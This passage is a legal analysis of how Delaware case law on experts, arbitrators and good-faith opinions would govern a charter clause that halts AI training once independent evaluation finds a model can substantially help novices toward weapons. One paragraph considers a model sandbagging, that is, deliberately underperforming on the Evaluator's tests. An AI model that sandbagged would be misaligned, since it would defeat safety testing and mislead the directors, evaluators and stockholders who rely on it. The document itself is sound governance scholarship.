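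| The board was honest but its tests were unreliable, and the model has probably reached the Threshold | Stockholder | Stockholder | Company |
| The directors ignored bad results to keep training, but the model has probably not reached the Threshold | Company | Company | Unclear |

In the second situation, a stockholder suing under version B could also claim that the directors breached their duty of care by failing to inform themselves. Tests that were bad enough might support that claim. But because the claim concerns the directors' conduct, winning it would not necessarily establish that the model had reached the Threshold.

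The third situation is unclear because a determination made in bad faith does not count and the charter names nobody else to make one. Rennie did not have to address this problem because he found no bad faith. A judge might order the board to decide again in good faith, or might hear the evidence and find the fact, in which case the company would win.

Under version B, directors might also avoid making a determination and argue that the duty has not begun without one. The stockholder would answer that a power to decide in good faith includes an obligation not to avoid deciding, and a judge would probably agree if the directors had seen worrying results. Section 141(c) would probably let a committee of directors make the determination, but it gives no such power to a chief executive or a safety team, so their decision would not substitute for the board's.

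### Minutes and test records

ThoughtWorks won in 2010 largely because its records showed current financial information and outside advice each quarter, a consistent method, and a reason for departing from AlixPartners' figures. An AI company would want its minutes to show which version of the model the testers examined, how long they worked on it, what tools they had, and how often the model refused. The minutes should also show that the directors saw the unfavorable results and heard from any staff who disagreed.

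The company's records had weakened its case in 2006. ThoughtWorks claimed a permanent right to set aside working capital, but Lamb found no mention of it in the board's minutes, its presentation to the funds or its email to employees about the coming redemption. He concluded that the company first claimed the right when it sued. An AI company would face the same problem if it first said in court that "substantial help" means at least doubling a novice's chance of success. The board should adopt its interpretation before the test results arrive, and use the same one in its minutes and the company's system cards.

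A court can give private messages more weight than board minutes. ThoughtWorks' general counsel testified that the company had told the funds they had no right to consent to a line of credit but could do so if they wanted. Lamb did not believe him, because the general counsel had emailed the funds at 10:17 one night hoping to have their signed consent by 9:30 the next morning. A safety researcher's message that a model "obviously" helps novices would be just as damaging to a board that had recorded the opposite.

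The dates on the records would matter too. A quarterly review was enough for a company whose finances changed gradually, but a model in training may improve a great deal in three months. If the board examined the March version and the stockholder's evidence concerns the May version, a judge may have no board determination about the later version to defer to.

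## Conditions a named expert decides: Terrell v. Kiromic and Bristol-Myers Squibb

Under Version C of the sample clause, the Evaluator makes the finding instead of the board. If the Evaluator reports that a model is below the Threshold and a stockholder disagrees, the judge must decide how much of the report to accept. Most of the Delaware law on this comes from cases about contracts that named an accountant or appraiser to settle a disputed point, often after the sale of a company. Judges in those cases ask whether the parties made that person an expert or an arbitrator, and whether the disputed point is one of fact or law.

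### Experts and arbitrators

In an expert determination, the parties have a specialist decide a specific question of fact and leave the rest of the dispute to a court. In an arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the court and can decide questions of fact and law and grant a remedy. A judge will set aside an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or bias.

Later judges have drawn heavily on Penton v. Informa, a 2018 Delaware opinion, to tell experts from arbitrators. A merger agreement had Ernst & Young resolve certain disputes "as an accounting expert only and not as an arbitrator". The buyer and seller disagreed about what evidence the accountants could consider, and the seller wanted the accountants to decide that themselves. An arbitrator could have done so, but Vice Chancellor Laster held that Ernst & Young was only an expert, so the contract set the limits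 of its job and a judge had to interpret the contract.

For harder cases, Laster pointed to a test proposed by a committee of the New York City Bar Association. The test is based on the type and scope of the decision-maker's authority. An expert uses specialized knowledge to resolve a specified issue of fact, while an arbitrator has powers like a judge's, including the power to rule on legal claims and award damages.

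Procedure also matters, because arbitrators normally hear both sides while experts may investigate on their own. In a 1910 case that Laster discussed, engineers valuing Omaha's waterworks had examined the water company's books without anyone from the city present. The US Supreme Court said this would have been misconduct in an arbitration but let the valuation stand because the engineers were acting as experts.

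Version C looks like an expert determination because it gives the Evaluator one question in its own field, sets no procedure and grants no power to order anything. The Evaluator could therefore test the model and question the company's engineers without inviting the stockholder's lawyers. A careful drafter would still add the words "as an expert and not as an arbitrator", which are standard in England and which Delaware judges usually enforce.

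### A committee that decided a question of law

The Delaware Supreme Court took up the distinction in *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc.* (Traynor, 2023). Jason Terrell, who consulted for the drug company Kiromic and later became a director, had received three grants of stock options. Kiromic believed a release in the third grant had canceled the first two, which covered about a million shares at 50 cents or less. After reverse stock splits, the third grant covered only 14,285 shares, at about $6.65 each.

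The third agreement sent any dispute about its interpretation to a committee of Kiromic's board, whose decision would be "final and binding". Neither side had mentioned this term until the Court of Chancery noticed it while preparing for a hearing. The court paused the case so that the committee could decide. The committee's three directors ruled for the company without giving reasons, and the court dismissed Terrell's suit a week after learning the result.

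Justice Traynor reversed the dismissal. He treated the process as an expert determination rather than an arbitration because the agreement set no procedure for hearing both sides, limited the committee to one kind of question and gave it no power to grant relief. He did so even though nobody had suggested that the directors were experts at reading contracts. The committee was entitled to decide first, but it had decided only questions of law, so the Court of Chancery had to interpret the agreement de novo.

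Kiromic had argued that a court could do nothing even if the committee's reading contradicted clear Delaware law. Traynor answered that this would let a conflicted committee favor the company, even in bad faith, "with impunity". He added that the committee's review was not a waste of time, because the company would have found it hard to challenge a decision in Terrell's favor.

The ruling also helps a stockholder under version B. Suppose the board honestly concludes that a model is below the Threshold because it thinks help is "substantial" only if it makes a novice five times as likely to succeed. The company would cite Baldwin, where an honest determination stood even if it was wrong. The stockholder would reply that the board has interpreted the charter, and that after Terrell a judge owes that interpretation no deference. The stockholder is probably right about the meaning of "substantial",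 but Baldwin would still protect the board's honest view of what the model can do.

### An appraiser whose figure stood

*Senior Housing Capital, LLC v. SHP Senior Housing Fund, LLC* (Strine, 2013) shows how differently a court treats a finding of fact. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, owned retirement homes in Florida with a manager called SHP. Their contract entitled SHP to a payment that depended partly on the homes' appraised value at the end of 2007. CalPERS had supplied the standard appraisal terms, which let CalPERS choose the appraiser.

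It chose Duff & Phelps, which valued the homes at $413 million. At that value, CalPERS owed SHP more than $40 million for the rise in the homes' value alone. CalPERS authorized the final appraisals in January 2008, but in June, after SHP had given notice that it was leaving, CalPERS ordered Duff & Phelps to lower them. When SHP sued, CalPERS asked the court to value the homes again.

Chancellor Strine refused, writing that parties who leave a figure to an appraiser are "stuck with what they bargained for" unless the challenger shows that the appraiser and the other party acted together in bad faith, or that the other party tainted the result through improper conduct, such as intentionally giving the appraiser false information. Under broader review, a judge with no training in valuing property would defeat the parties' decision to use someone who had it.

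Strine called the question of how closely to review an appraisal "relatively novel" and said he would have ruled for SHP even if he had valued the homes himself. Ten years later, Traynor quoted Strine's standard in Terrell and noted that the appraiser had decided a narrow issue of fact within its expertise. Traynor also found guidance in a District of Columbia decision under which an expert's factual findings stand unless there was "fraud or mistake". If Delaware courts adopted that wording, a stockholder might be able to challenge an honest but serious error in the Evaluator's tests, which Strine's wording would not allow.

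### The Padlock antibody

Bristol-Myers Squibb bought Padlock Therapeutics, a small biotechnology company, in 2016 for $150 million plus up to $450 million in milestone payments, which a buyer owes a company's former owners if specified events happen after the sale. Bristol-Myers Squibb would owe $50 million when it began the first Phase 1 trial of a "Product".

The conditions for an antibody to count as a Product were partly biochemical and partly legal. A particular region of the antibody had to match the same region of a listed Padlock antibody, or differ from it by no more than three amino acids. Making or selling the antibody also had to infringe certain patent claims. In late 2023 Bristol-Myers Squibb began a clinical trial of an antibody that Padlock's former owners said came from one of theirs. The company refused to pay, saying the patent condition was not met.

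The contract sent disputes about whether something was a Product to an "Expert", a disinterested person with "appropriate scientific, technical and regulatory expertise". The former owners' representative sued in the Court of Chancery and argued that the Expert's role was only to make an expert determination. In *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Bristol-Myers Squibb Co.* (Winston, 2025), the court held that the contract called for arbitration. Patricia Winston, who wrote the opinion, is a judge of Delaware's Superior Court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers' $450 Million Earnout Pay Fight Sent to Arbitrator* (2025).

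Winston began with the wording of the clause, which required the parties to "submit for arbitration" any matters they could not settle. Another clause had an accounting firm act "as an expert and not as an arbitrator", so the drafters knew how to ask for an expert determination and had not done so in this one.

She then looked at the decision-maker's role. Both sides could submit documents and take part in any hearing. The decision-maker had to apply the contract's definitions, which the former owners' lawyer conceded would involve something close to a patent infringement analysis, and determine whether the milestone event had occurred. A finding that it had could make Bristol-Myers Squibb liable for millions of dollars.

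Winston dismissed the two claims that depended on these questions and paused a third, which alleged that the company had manipulated its patent applications to avoid paying. So she never had to decide anything about the antibody.

Her point about liability is not enough to distinguish an arbitrator from an appraiser, because almost any binding finding can make somebody liable. Duff & Phelps's figure made CalPERS liable for tens of millions of dollars, yet Strine treated the firm as an appraiser, not an arbitrator. The better distinction is that Duff & Phelps supplied a number for a formula, while the Padlock decision-maker had to decide whether the whole trigger had occurred, including its legal part.

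That could cause trouble for version C, in which the Evaluator determines whether a model "has reached the Threshold". A company that wanted to keep the dispute out of court could argue that the Evaluator, too, decides the whole trigger. The stockholder would reply that version C does not mention arbitration or set a procedure, and that the Evaluator does not decide an issue like patent infringement.

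### Labels and concessions

Delaware judges have also found an expert determination where the contract said "arbitrator". Pierson Ferdinand's *Calling Your Accountant An "Arbitrator" Doesn't Make It So* (2026) describes Driven v. Jimenez, decided in March 2026. The parties had agreed that an accountant "shall act as an arbitrator" in calculating parts of a closing statement. Vice Chancellor Will held that the accountant was an expert because the accountant's role was limited to resolving three specific accounting disputes.

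That meant the Court of Chancery had no jurisdiction under Delaware's arbitration statute, and Will dismissed the case so that it could move to the Superior Court. A suit under the sample clause would not have that problem, because Section 111 of the Delaware Code lets anyone bring a claim to interpret or enforce a charter in the Court of Chancery.

A litigant can also lose the argument by conceding it. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Stillfront Midco AB* (Traynor, 2026), Stillfront had bought the video game company Kixeye for $90 million and agreed to pay an earnout of up to $30 million more if Kixeye's adjusted earnings for 2019 exceeded $15 million. Stillfront calculated those earnings at about $6.7 million. Fortis, which represented the sellers, sued, alleging that Stillfront had cut marketing in bad faith to reduce the earnout and had withheld information.

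Under the contract, disagreements about the amount went to an accounting firm, which it called the "Arbitrator". Fortis wanted the Court of Chancery to hear the bad-faith claims, but its lawyer told the court there was "no dispute" that the parties had agreed to arbitrate something. The court sent the whole case to the accounting firm BDO. Jeffrey Katz of BDO held a one-day hearing without witnesses, found too little evidence of bad faith and awarded Fortis nothing.

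On appeal, Fortis argued that the contract had called only for an expert determination. The Delaware Supreme Court held Fortis to its earlier position. Katz could therefore decide whether Stillfront had acted in bad faith, because that affected the size of the earnout. He could also decide what information Fortis was entitled to see.

Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, in *Delaware Supreme Court Guidance on ADR Provisions to Resolve Earnout Disputes*, emphasize that this authority was broad, covering legal issues and claims that involved no calculation. But according to Ervine (2026), in *DE Supreme*, the law firm Fried Frank thought the court would probably have found an expert determination without the concession. Stillfront is therefore weak support for treating an Evaluator as an arbitrator, but a stockholder's lawyer should avoid calling the Evaluator one in an early brief.

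### Definitions and calculations

In Second Run v. 1WorldSync, decided in April 2026, a Superior Court judge had to separate the meaning of a term from the calculation that used it (Pierson Ferdinand, *Calculation Or Interpretation?*, 2026). The buyer of a software business owed the seller extra payments if the business's "annual recurring revenue" increased. The seller complained that the buyer had discounted revenue from subscription add-ons and from products with a free basic version. The contract gave an accounting firm disputes "arising from the calculation" of the payments, so the buyer wanted the firm to decide.

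Judge Miller kept the case in court because the seller was disputing which kinds of revenue counted, not the buyer's arithmetic. The contract's definition was ambiguous on that point, and resolving the ambiguity was "well outside" the accounting firm's authority.

In August the Court of Chancery ruled in Georgia Security Solutions v. NewCBN, a dispute over a $6 million earnout, that the judge would decide the legal claims before the accountant calculated the earnout, according to Wachtell Lipton (2026). Those claims included whether the buyer had breached its promises and the seller's right to information. The court treated the accountant's process as an expert determination, even though the contract said the accountant's decision would be "deemed to be an arbitration award", but it did let the accountant interpret terms tied to the calculation.

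### Meaning and measurement under version C

These cases suggest splitting the question "has the model reached the Threshold?" in two. The judge would decide what the Threshold means, and the Evaluator would measure what the model can do.

Suppose the Evaluator ran the trial imagined earlier, in which the model doubled the number of novices who completed an exercise, from 10 in 100 to 20. The Evaluator reported that the model was below the Threshold, because the Evaluator considers help substantial only if it triples the success rate. The stockholder could not ask the judge to prefer another expert's estimate that 30 novices would have succeeded. But the stockholder could argue that doubling the rate is enough under the charter, and the judge would decide that point de novo.

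If the judge agreed, the Evaluator's own figures would seem to show that the model had reached the Threshold. The company would reasonably object that version C still requires the Evaluator to make a determination. In a trial of this size, the true increase could easily be smaller than a doubling, and how far to trust the result is a question of measurement. The judge would probably tell the Evaluator what "substantial" means and let it apply that meaning.

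Other questions are harder to assign to either the judge or the Evaluator. If the Evaluator leaves out participants who have taken a college biology course, it has decided who counts as a novice. That question resembles the dispute in Second Run over which revenue counted, so a judge should decide it. The company could cite Georgia Security and reply that "novice" is a term tied to the measurement. Choosing a harmless laboratory exercise to stand in for work on a weapon is more clearly the Evaluator's job, because it requires knowing which skills the two share.

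The company might argue that "as determined by the Evaluator" also lets the Evaluator decide what the Threshold means. Terrell allows parties to give an expert that job, but the company would gain little because the judge would review the Evaluator's reading without deference. The Evaluator could give its reading first, and the judge might pause a lawsuit filed before then.

The table shows how much would change if the Evaluator were an arbitrator.

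| Question | Who decides if the Evaluator is an expert | Who decides if the Evaluator is an arbitrator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much help is "substantial"? | The judge, de novo | The Evaluator |
| How many novices succeed with the model's help? | The Evaluator, unless someone acted in bad faith or tainted the result | The Evaluator |
| Did the company give the Evaluator the information it owed? | The judge | The Evaluator |
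| Has the company broken the charter? | The judge | The Evaluator, if the charter gives it the whole dispute |

The split between law and fact would be hard to apply to a report that gave no reasons. Kiromic's committee gave only its conclusions. That was workable because it had decided only questions of law. If an Evaluator wrote only "below the Threshold", a judge could not tell whether the Evaluator had found little uplift or had set a high bar for "substantial". A charter should require the Evaluator to state its definitions and its measurements separately.

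The company might also ask the judge to reject the Evaluator's finding that a model *has* reached the Threshold. Senior Housing would be a strong precedent against the company. CalPERS had written the appraisal terms and chosen the appraiser, and Strine relied on both facts in holding it to the result. A stockholder who bought shares on the market neither wrote the charter nor chose the Evaluator, and could argue for closer review when the Evaluator finds in the company's favor. A judge would probably apply the same standard to the stockholder and the company, because the stockholder bought shares in a company whose public charter named the Evaluator.

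### What would taint the Evaluator's finding

The clearest case of taint would resemble Strine's example of false information. Suppose the company gave the Evaluator an early version of a model and described it as the latest. A low score would then reveal little about the model in dispute, and the company would have caused the error. If the company had instead disclosed that the version was weaker, and the Evaluator had allowed for this, the stockholder would only be disagreeing with the Evaluator's judgment.

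The stockholder might not need to prove misconduct if the Evaluator tested the wrong thing. In AIU v. Lexes (2003), appraisers had included losses that an insurance policy excluded. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a court decides whether appraisers have gone beyond the job the contract gave them. If the charter covers the underlying model, an Evaluator that tested only the public product, with its safeguards, arguably did not do the job the charter gave it.

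Restricted access is harder to judge. If the charter promised the Evaluator the company's internal test records, withholding them would breach the charter, and the stockholder could argue that the breach tainted the finding. If the charter said nothing about access, the stockholder would have to rely on the implied duty of good faith, which forbids arbitrary or unreasonable conduct that deprives the other side of its bargain. It would be good evidence for the stockholder if the company had refused a written request from the Evaluator. The claim would be much weaker if the Evaluator had accepted ten days of testing without complaint.

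An arbitrator may be able to demand more documents than an expert can. Katz granted Fortis's broad request for documents, and Stillfront produced more than 10,000 pages. An expert has that power only if the contract grants it, so a drafter using version C should list what the company must hand over.

Pressure on the Evaluator can also make a finding unreliable. When SHP left the fund, another appraiser, Cushman & Wakefield, valued the homes to set a price for SHP's 5 percent interest. Strine found that CalPERS had improperly coerced the firm into lowering its figures. He reversed the reduction and kept the rest of the appraisal. Similarly, if a company pressed the Evaluator to withdraw a draft finding that a model had reached the Threshold, a judge could restore that finding.

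Commenting on a draft is not necessarily improper. SHP had asked an earlier appraiser to correct errors that overstated future cash flows as well as errors that understated them. An arrangement like METR's, which let Anthropic review and edit a summary, would therefore not taint a finding by itself. The judge would want to know which changes the company had asked for and why the Evaluator had made them.

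The company would normally pay the Evaluator, but that alone would probably not be enough either. CalPERS hired its appraisers from a group of firms it used regularly, and Strine still treated their work as binding. But in the main dispute he was enforcing an appraisal against CalPERS, the party that had hired the firm, whereas a stockholder would be complaining that the Evaluator had favored the company that paid it.

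The facts in Stillfront are closer to that complaint. Fortis discovered that Stillfront's law firm, DLA Piper, had emailed BDO about hiring it for an unrelated case soon after BDO took on the earnout dispute. Katz was copied on the emails, but BDO was never hired for that case. DLA Piper also represented an affiliate of BDO in other matters.

Traynor held that neither connection justified setting the award aside. A connection justifies that only if it is a substantial relationship that the arbitrator failed to disclose and that a reasonable person would find "powerfully suggestive of bias". He contrasted these connections with an earlier case in which the defendant's lawyer was representing the arbitrator in a separate lawsuit at the same time. Fortis's expert said BDO had broken the accounting profession's disclosure standards, but Traynor held that this was not enough either.

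That test applies to arbitrators, and Strine's requirement of bad faith or improper conduct would be at least as hard to meet. A fee that the charter provides for would not meet either standard, but a secret bonus for a reassuring result probably would. An undisclosed consulting contract that supplied half of the Evaluator's income would be a closer case, and the stockholder would need evidence that it had affected the finding.

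These rules don't handle sandbagging well, where a model deliberately does worse on the Evaluator's tests. If nobody knew about it, there would be no bad faith and no improper conduct by the company, so the finding would probably stand, although the stockholder could try to rely on the "mistake" exception. If the company's own monitoring had revealed the sandbagging and the company had kept quiet, a judge could treat its silence much like supplying false information.

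### Section 115(a) and an Evaluator with an arbitrator's powers

A drafter might want to avoid these arguments by making the Evaluator an arbitrator. That would usually be lawful in a private contract, but in a charter it may conflict with section 115(a) of the Delaware Code, which bars charter provisions that "prohibit bringing" internal corporate claims in Delaware's courts.

Internal corporate claims include claims that directors violated their duties and claims over which the corporation statute gives the Court of Chancery jurisdiction. Section 111 gives the court jurisdiction over suits to enforce a charter, so a stockholder's suit under the sample clause is an internal corporate claim.

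Suppose the charter provided that the Evaluator "shall finally resolve any dispute about compliance with this clause". A judge who followed the Padlock decision would dismiss the stockholder's suit in favor of arbitration, and no Delaware court would hear the claim. The clause therefore looks like the kind of prohibition section 115(a) forbids. Winston's opinion lends some support to this reading, because she quoted an earlier decision that called an arbitration provision "a special type of forum selection clause", and section 115 covers forum selection.

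The company would reply that the stockholder can still file a suit and ask a court to set aside a biased award. That reply is weak, because a court that checks an award for bias does not hear the claim itself. The company might also argue that the Federal Arbitration Act, which favors arbitration, overrides the state statute, and that argument is harder to assess. No Delaware ruling appears to address an Evaluator with an arbitrator's powers, so the conflict with the state statute is an inference from the statute's wording.

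The company could not avoid the problem by calling the dispute technical rather than corporate. Section 115(c) lets a charter choose where stockholders bring other claims related to the company's business, but the charter must leave them at least one Delaware court.

An expert determination fits section 115(a) much better. The stockholder can sue in the Court of Chancery, where the judge interprets the charter and decides whether the company has broken it. The judge takes only the measurement from the Evaluator, as section 102(d) permits. If a charter's wording were ambiguous, a judge would have good reason to read it as calling for an expert determination, because that reading would keep the clause valid.

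Winston had no such reason in the Padlock case, because section 115(a) covers charters and bylaws but not merger agreements. It doesn't cover separate contracts with investors either, so an AI company could probably agree in one with a safety-minded investor that the Evaluator would arbitrate their disputes.

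## Opinions obtained by the company: Williams and Boardwalk

A charter could leave the finding to a professional whom the company hires for the purpose. The clause might read:

> The Corporation shall suspend training of any model unless an independent testing firm has given its written opinion that the model has not reached the Threshold.

Unlike version C, this opinion clause names no Evaluator, so the company can choose its own tester. Delaware judges have twice had to decide what a condition like this requires, both times in cases involving pipeline companies and opinions from lawyers. The law firm in Williams refused to give an opinion that its client no longer wanted, while the firm in Boardwalk gave one that its client wanted very much.

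### Latham's refusal

In September 2015, the pipeline companies Energy Transfer and Williams agreed to merge. Williams's stockholders would receive shares and about $6 billion in cash. The merger depended on a written opinion from Latham & Watkins, Energy Transfer's own tax lawyers, that the transfer of Williams's assets "should" be tax-free. Tax lawyers use "should" for a conclusion that is quite likely to survive a challenge. It is stronger than "more likely than not" and weaker than "will".

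The energy market then fell, and Energy Transfer wanted to get out of the deal. In March 2016 its head of tax, Brad Whitehurst, asked Latham about a possible problem. Energy Transfer was due to pay $6 billion for a fixed number of shares that were now worth only $2 billion to $3 billion. The tax authorities might treat the overpayment as a disguised cash payment for Williams's assets, which would lead to a tax bill estimated at about $1 billion. Latham had thought the opinion fairly straightforward, but two weeks later the firm said it could not give it.

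Williams sued and accused Latham of bad faith. In *The Williams Companies, Inc. v. Energy Transfer Equity, L.P.* (Glasscock, 2016), the tax experts disagreed widely. Howard Abrams, a professor testifying for Williams, said no reasonable tax lawyer could share Latham's view. Williams's law firm Cravath would have given a "should" opinion. Gibson Dunn, also working for Williams, first found it "tough to get to a should" and later arrived at a "weak-should". Energy Transfer's expert, Professor Ethan Yale, thought the deal had been flawed from the start. Bill McKee of Morgan Lewis, whom Energy Transfer had asked for a fresh look, thought so too, but said he had never understood Latham's theory.

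Vice Chancellor Glasscock did not decide which of them was right. He wrote that the parties could have left the question to a court, an arbitrator or an academic, but they had chosen Latham, so he asked only whether Latham had applied its "independent expertise" to the facts and refused in good faith. The experts' views were still relevant, because if Abrams had been right that no competent lawyer could agree with Latham, that would have been evidence that Latham did not believe its own conclusion. The range of views persuaded Glasscock that the question put to Latham was close.

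Glasscock looked at the refusal with "a somewhat jaundiced eye" because it suited Latham's client so well. But Latham's lawyers had spent more than 1,000 hours on the question, and nothing in the record showed Energy Transfer telling them what to conclude. The partners were obviously embarrassed at having missed the issue earlier. Glasscock believed their testimony, partly because he thought the firm's reputation mattered more to it than pleasing one client.

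That reasoning would be less persuasive if applied to an AI tester. Latham had many other clients, but a firm that tests advanced models for biological risk may have only a few possible customers. A reputation for refusing to clear models could lose it more business than a reputation for leniency.

### Energy Transfer's efforts to get the opinion

Energy Transfer had promised to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to obtain Latham's opinion. Glasscock accepted that Energy Transfer had not behaved like an enthusiastic partner. But Williams could not identify anything it could have done to lead Latham, acting in good faith, to give the opinion. Cravath had proposed two ways to restructure the deal, but Latham had concluded that neither would solve the problem.

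Glasscock contrasted this with Hexion v. Huntsman, a 2008 case in which a buyer regretted agreeing to a merger. The buyer knowingly gave an adviser misleading information and obtained an opinion that the combined company would be insolvent. It then used that opinion to wreck its own financing. Glasscock said his decision would probably have been different if Energy Transfer had coerced or misled Latham.

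The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2017, but the majority thought Glasscock had read the company's promise too narrowly. Energy Transfer had to take reasonable steps to get the opinion and avoid obstructing it. If it had broken that promise, it had to prove that the breach did not materially contribute to Latham's refusal. Glasscock had written in a footnote that the result would be the same whichever side had the burden of proof, and the majority accepted this. Chief Justice Strine dissented and would have sent the case back for Glasscock to reconsider the company's conduct under the correct standard.

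The burden-of-proof rule from Williams could help a stockholder. Suppose a charter requires the company to give its tester full access to a model, and the company withholds the records of its internal tests. The stockholder would struggle to prove what the tester would have concluded with those records. If a judge applied the rule, the company would have to prove that withholding them made no material difference.

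### How Baker Botts reached its opinion

Loews, a holding company, formed Boardwalk Pipeline Partners in 2005 and sold part of it to the public. Loews controlled Boardwalk's general partner, which had an option to buy out the public investors. To use the option, the general partner first needed an opinion of counsel, acceptable to the general partner, that Boardwalk's tax status had, or was reasonably likely to have, a "material adverse effect" on the maximum rates its pipelines could charge.

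In March 2018 the federal energy regulator announced that partnerships like Boardwalk could no longer count an income tax allowance among the costs used to set those rates. *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (Traynor, 2025) describes how Ben Johnson, the Boardwalk executive in charge of rates, concluded that the pipelines were largely protected. Most customers paid negotiated or discounted rates, and the maximum rates would change only if someone brought a case before the regulator, which seemed unlikely. The regulator also had not decided how to treat the pipelines' deferred taxes, and that decision could raise the maximum rates instead of lowering them.

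Loews's general counsel, Marc Alpert, asked Mike Rosenwasser of the law firm Baker Botts for the opinion. Rosenwasser reasoned that removing the tax allowance would reduce maximum rates, because those rates depend on costs and the allowance is one of them. His reasoning left out deferred taxes and whether anyone would bring a case. Greg Wagner, the firm's specialist in energy regulation, told Loews that the regulator's actions were not final and probably would not affect Boardwalk's rates. Moments later, Alpert called Rosenwasser, who assured him that "we're already there".

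Johnson then supplied figures for the opinion by calculating how far each pipeline's costs would fall, assuming they would have to return their deferred taxes to customers. Barry Sullivan, an expert Baker Botts had brought in, called the resulting "indicative rate" meaningless, because the regulator looks at all of a pipeline's costs together. Baker Botts used the figures anyway. The firm also assumed in its opinion that the regulator would not amend its policy and that every customer would pay the maximum rate, although it knew most customers did not.

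Baker Botts sent Loews a preliminary version of its opinion in April. Around the same time, Boardwalk told the regulator in a public filing that it could not "correctly assess" the effect on its costs until the regulator settled the treatment of deferred taxes. Rosenwasser underlined that passage in his copy and put two stars beside it. The final opinion, delivered on June 29, was substantially the same as the preliminary one.

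The general partner completed the buyout on July 18 for about $1.5 billion. Hours later, the regulator announced final decisions that would have no ascertainable effect on Boardwalk's maximum rates.

The investors sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery. In *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2021), Vice Chancellor Laster ruled for them after a four-day trial. He found that Baker Botts had not given its opinion in good faith and called the opinion "a contrived effort to generate the client's desired result". He awarded the investors nearly $690 million.

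### Skadden's role and the later rulings

Loews had hired a second law firm, Skadden, to advise whether the general partner should accept Baker Botts's opinion. Skadden refused to say whether the effect on rates was materially adverse, and its lawyers thought a fall of 11 percent was probably not enough. Mike Naeve, a Skadden partner and former commissioner at the regulator, wrote to a colleague that he would prefer to wait if he were in Baker Botts's position.

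Rosenwasser then tried a third firm, Richards Layton. He told it that an expert had predicted that the pipelines' revenue would fall by about 12 to 16 percent, but the figures were for a fall in their costs. A partner there said he would have a "hard time" calling a permanent 12 percent drop immaterial. Skadden eventually advised that accepting Baker Botts's opinion would be within the general partner's reasonable judgment, but stated that it had not done the analysis for that opinion itself.

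The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's award in 2022 because of Skadden's advice. The partnership agreement protected the general partner from damages unless it acted in bad faith or engaged in other serious misconduct. The agreement also conclusively presumed good faith when the general partner relied on advice that it reasonably believed was within a professional's expertise. The court held that the general partner had reasonably relied on Skadden, so it owed no damages. The court did not decide whether Baker Botts had acted in good faith.

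When the case returned to him, Laster took this to mean that there had been no breach, and in 2024 he dismissed the investors' remaining claims. In December 2025 the Supreme Court held, three to two, that he had misread its decision. Justice Traynor wrote that the general partner had breached the agreement, because an opinion given in bad faith did not satisfy the condition. He rejected the defendants' argument that the first opinion did not need to be in good faith if a second firm had found it acceptable, calling it "an unacceptable end run around Williams".

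The general partner still owed no damages, but the court revived a claim that Loews had wrongfully interfered with the partnership agreement. In a short order on January 20, 2026, it also revived part of a claim that the buyout had unjustly enriched Loews (*Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, 2026). As of that order, both claims were going back to the Court of Chancery. Loews Corporation (2025) maintains that its 2018 process was appropriate.

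Skadden's advice protected the general partner from damages but did not satisfy the condition. Similarly, a second firm's reassurance may protect an AI company's directors personally, but the duty to suspend training would still apply if the first firm gave its opinion in bad faith and the second firm had not given a proper opinion of its own.

### The disagreement over bad faith

Justices LeGrow and Valihura, who dissented in 2025, agreed that counsel had to act in good faith. They thought Laster had interpreted the option for himself and then treated Baker Botts's different interpretation as a sign of bad faith, when he should have deferred to the firm's reading. They conceded that the record was "far from perfect" for the defendants but did not think it showed bad faith.

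The majority upheld Laster's findings because the evidence supported them, even if it could also have supported others. Many of Laster's findings concerned what Baker Botts knew and whether Rosenwasser was a truthful witness, which an appeals court rarely questions. Glasscock had believed Latham's partners, and that finding was similarly hard to challenge on appeal.

The same disagreement could arise if an AI tester set a higher bar for "substantial help" than the judge would. Under the dissenters' approach, the tester's reading would not show bad faith without other evidence, such as a message in which the tester admitted that the charter probably meant a lower bar. The majority also did not say that a wrong interpretation is enough by itself to show bad faith.

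The stockholder could also cite Terrell and ask the judge to interpret the charter de novo, even if the tester's opinion was honest. The company would reply that the opinion clause calls for the tester's opinion, including on what "substantial" means. The stockholder's argument is stronger if the charter defines "substantial", because the tester then has less to interpret.

### Choosing the tester and supplying its assumptions

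An AI company would not act in bad faith merely by hiring a tester it already knew. In Williams, Latham was Energy Transfer's regular adviser on the deal, and both sides had agreed to rely on it. But a judge would scrutinize a tester more closely if it had a personal stake in the answer. Rosenwasser had drafted Boardwalk's option in 2005, and Laster found that he wanted the option to do what his client thought it should. A tester that had helped write the company's capability threshold might similarly want its own work to succeed.

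The opinion clause requires an "independent" firm, which rules out the company's own staff and probably its subsidiaries. It is less clear whether the word rules out a firm that earns half its income from the company. A charter should define independence because the good-faith test applies to the tester's actual state of mind, and a tester can honestly come to share its main client's views.

Testers have to make assumptions, and a company may properly supply some of them, such as how much computing power a typical user can afford. But according to Morris James' *Chancery Finds General Partner Breached Partnership Agreement in Exercising Call Right*, an opinion is at risk when the professional and the client work together on counterfactual assumptions designed to produce the client's desired result.

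Suppose the company asks the tester to assume that novices will use the model only through its public product, where safeguards block most biology questions. If the charter covers the underlying model, that assumption determines the result before any testing begins. A court would have strong reason to reject the opinion if the company's engineers had also told the tester that outsiders regularly get around the safeguards.

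A tester could also repeat the mistake in Rosenwasser's reasoning. It might argue that novices fail mainly because they lack practical laboratory skills, that a text model cannot teach those skills, and that the model therefore gives no substantial help. This leaves out help with planning, choosing equipment and working out why an experiment failed. A tester that honestly overlooked these might only be careless, but one that dropped them after its own biologists had raised them, because they did not support the conclusion it wanted, would look more like Baker Botts.

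The company's public statements could undermine an opinion too. If the company told a regulator that current tests cannot show whether a model helps novices, and obtained an opinion based on those tests the same week, a stockholder would rely on the contradiction, as the investors did in Boardwalk. If the opinion actually used a new and better test, the company could explain that.

### A second report after an unwelcome first one

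Asking for a second opinion is not improper in itself. Energy Transfer consulted Morgan Lewis while Latham was still studying the problem, and Glasscock treated the second firm's agreement as support for Latham. An AI company might have a good reason to commission a second test if the first tester examined an old version of the model or made a grading error.

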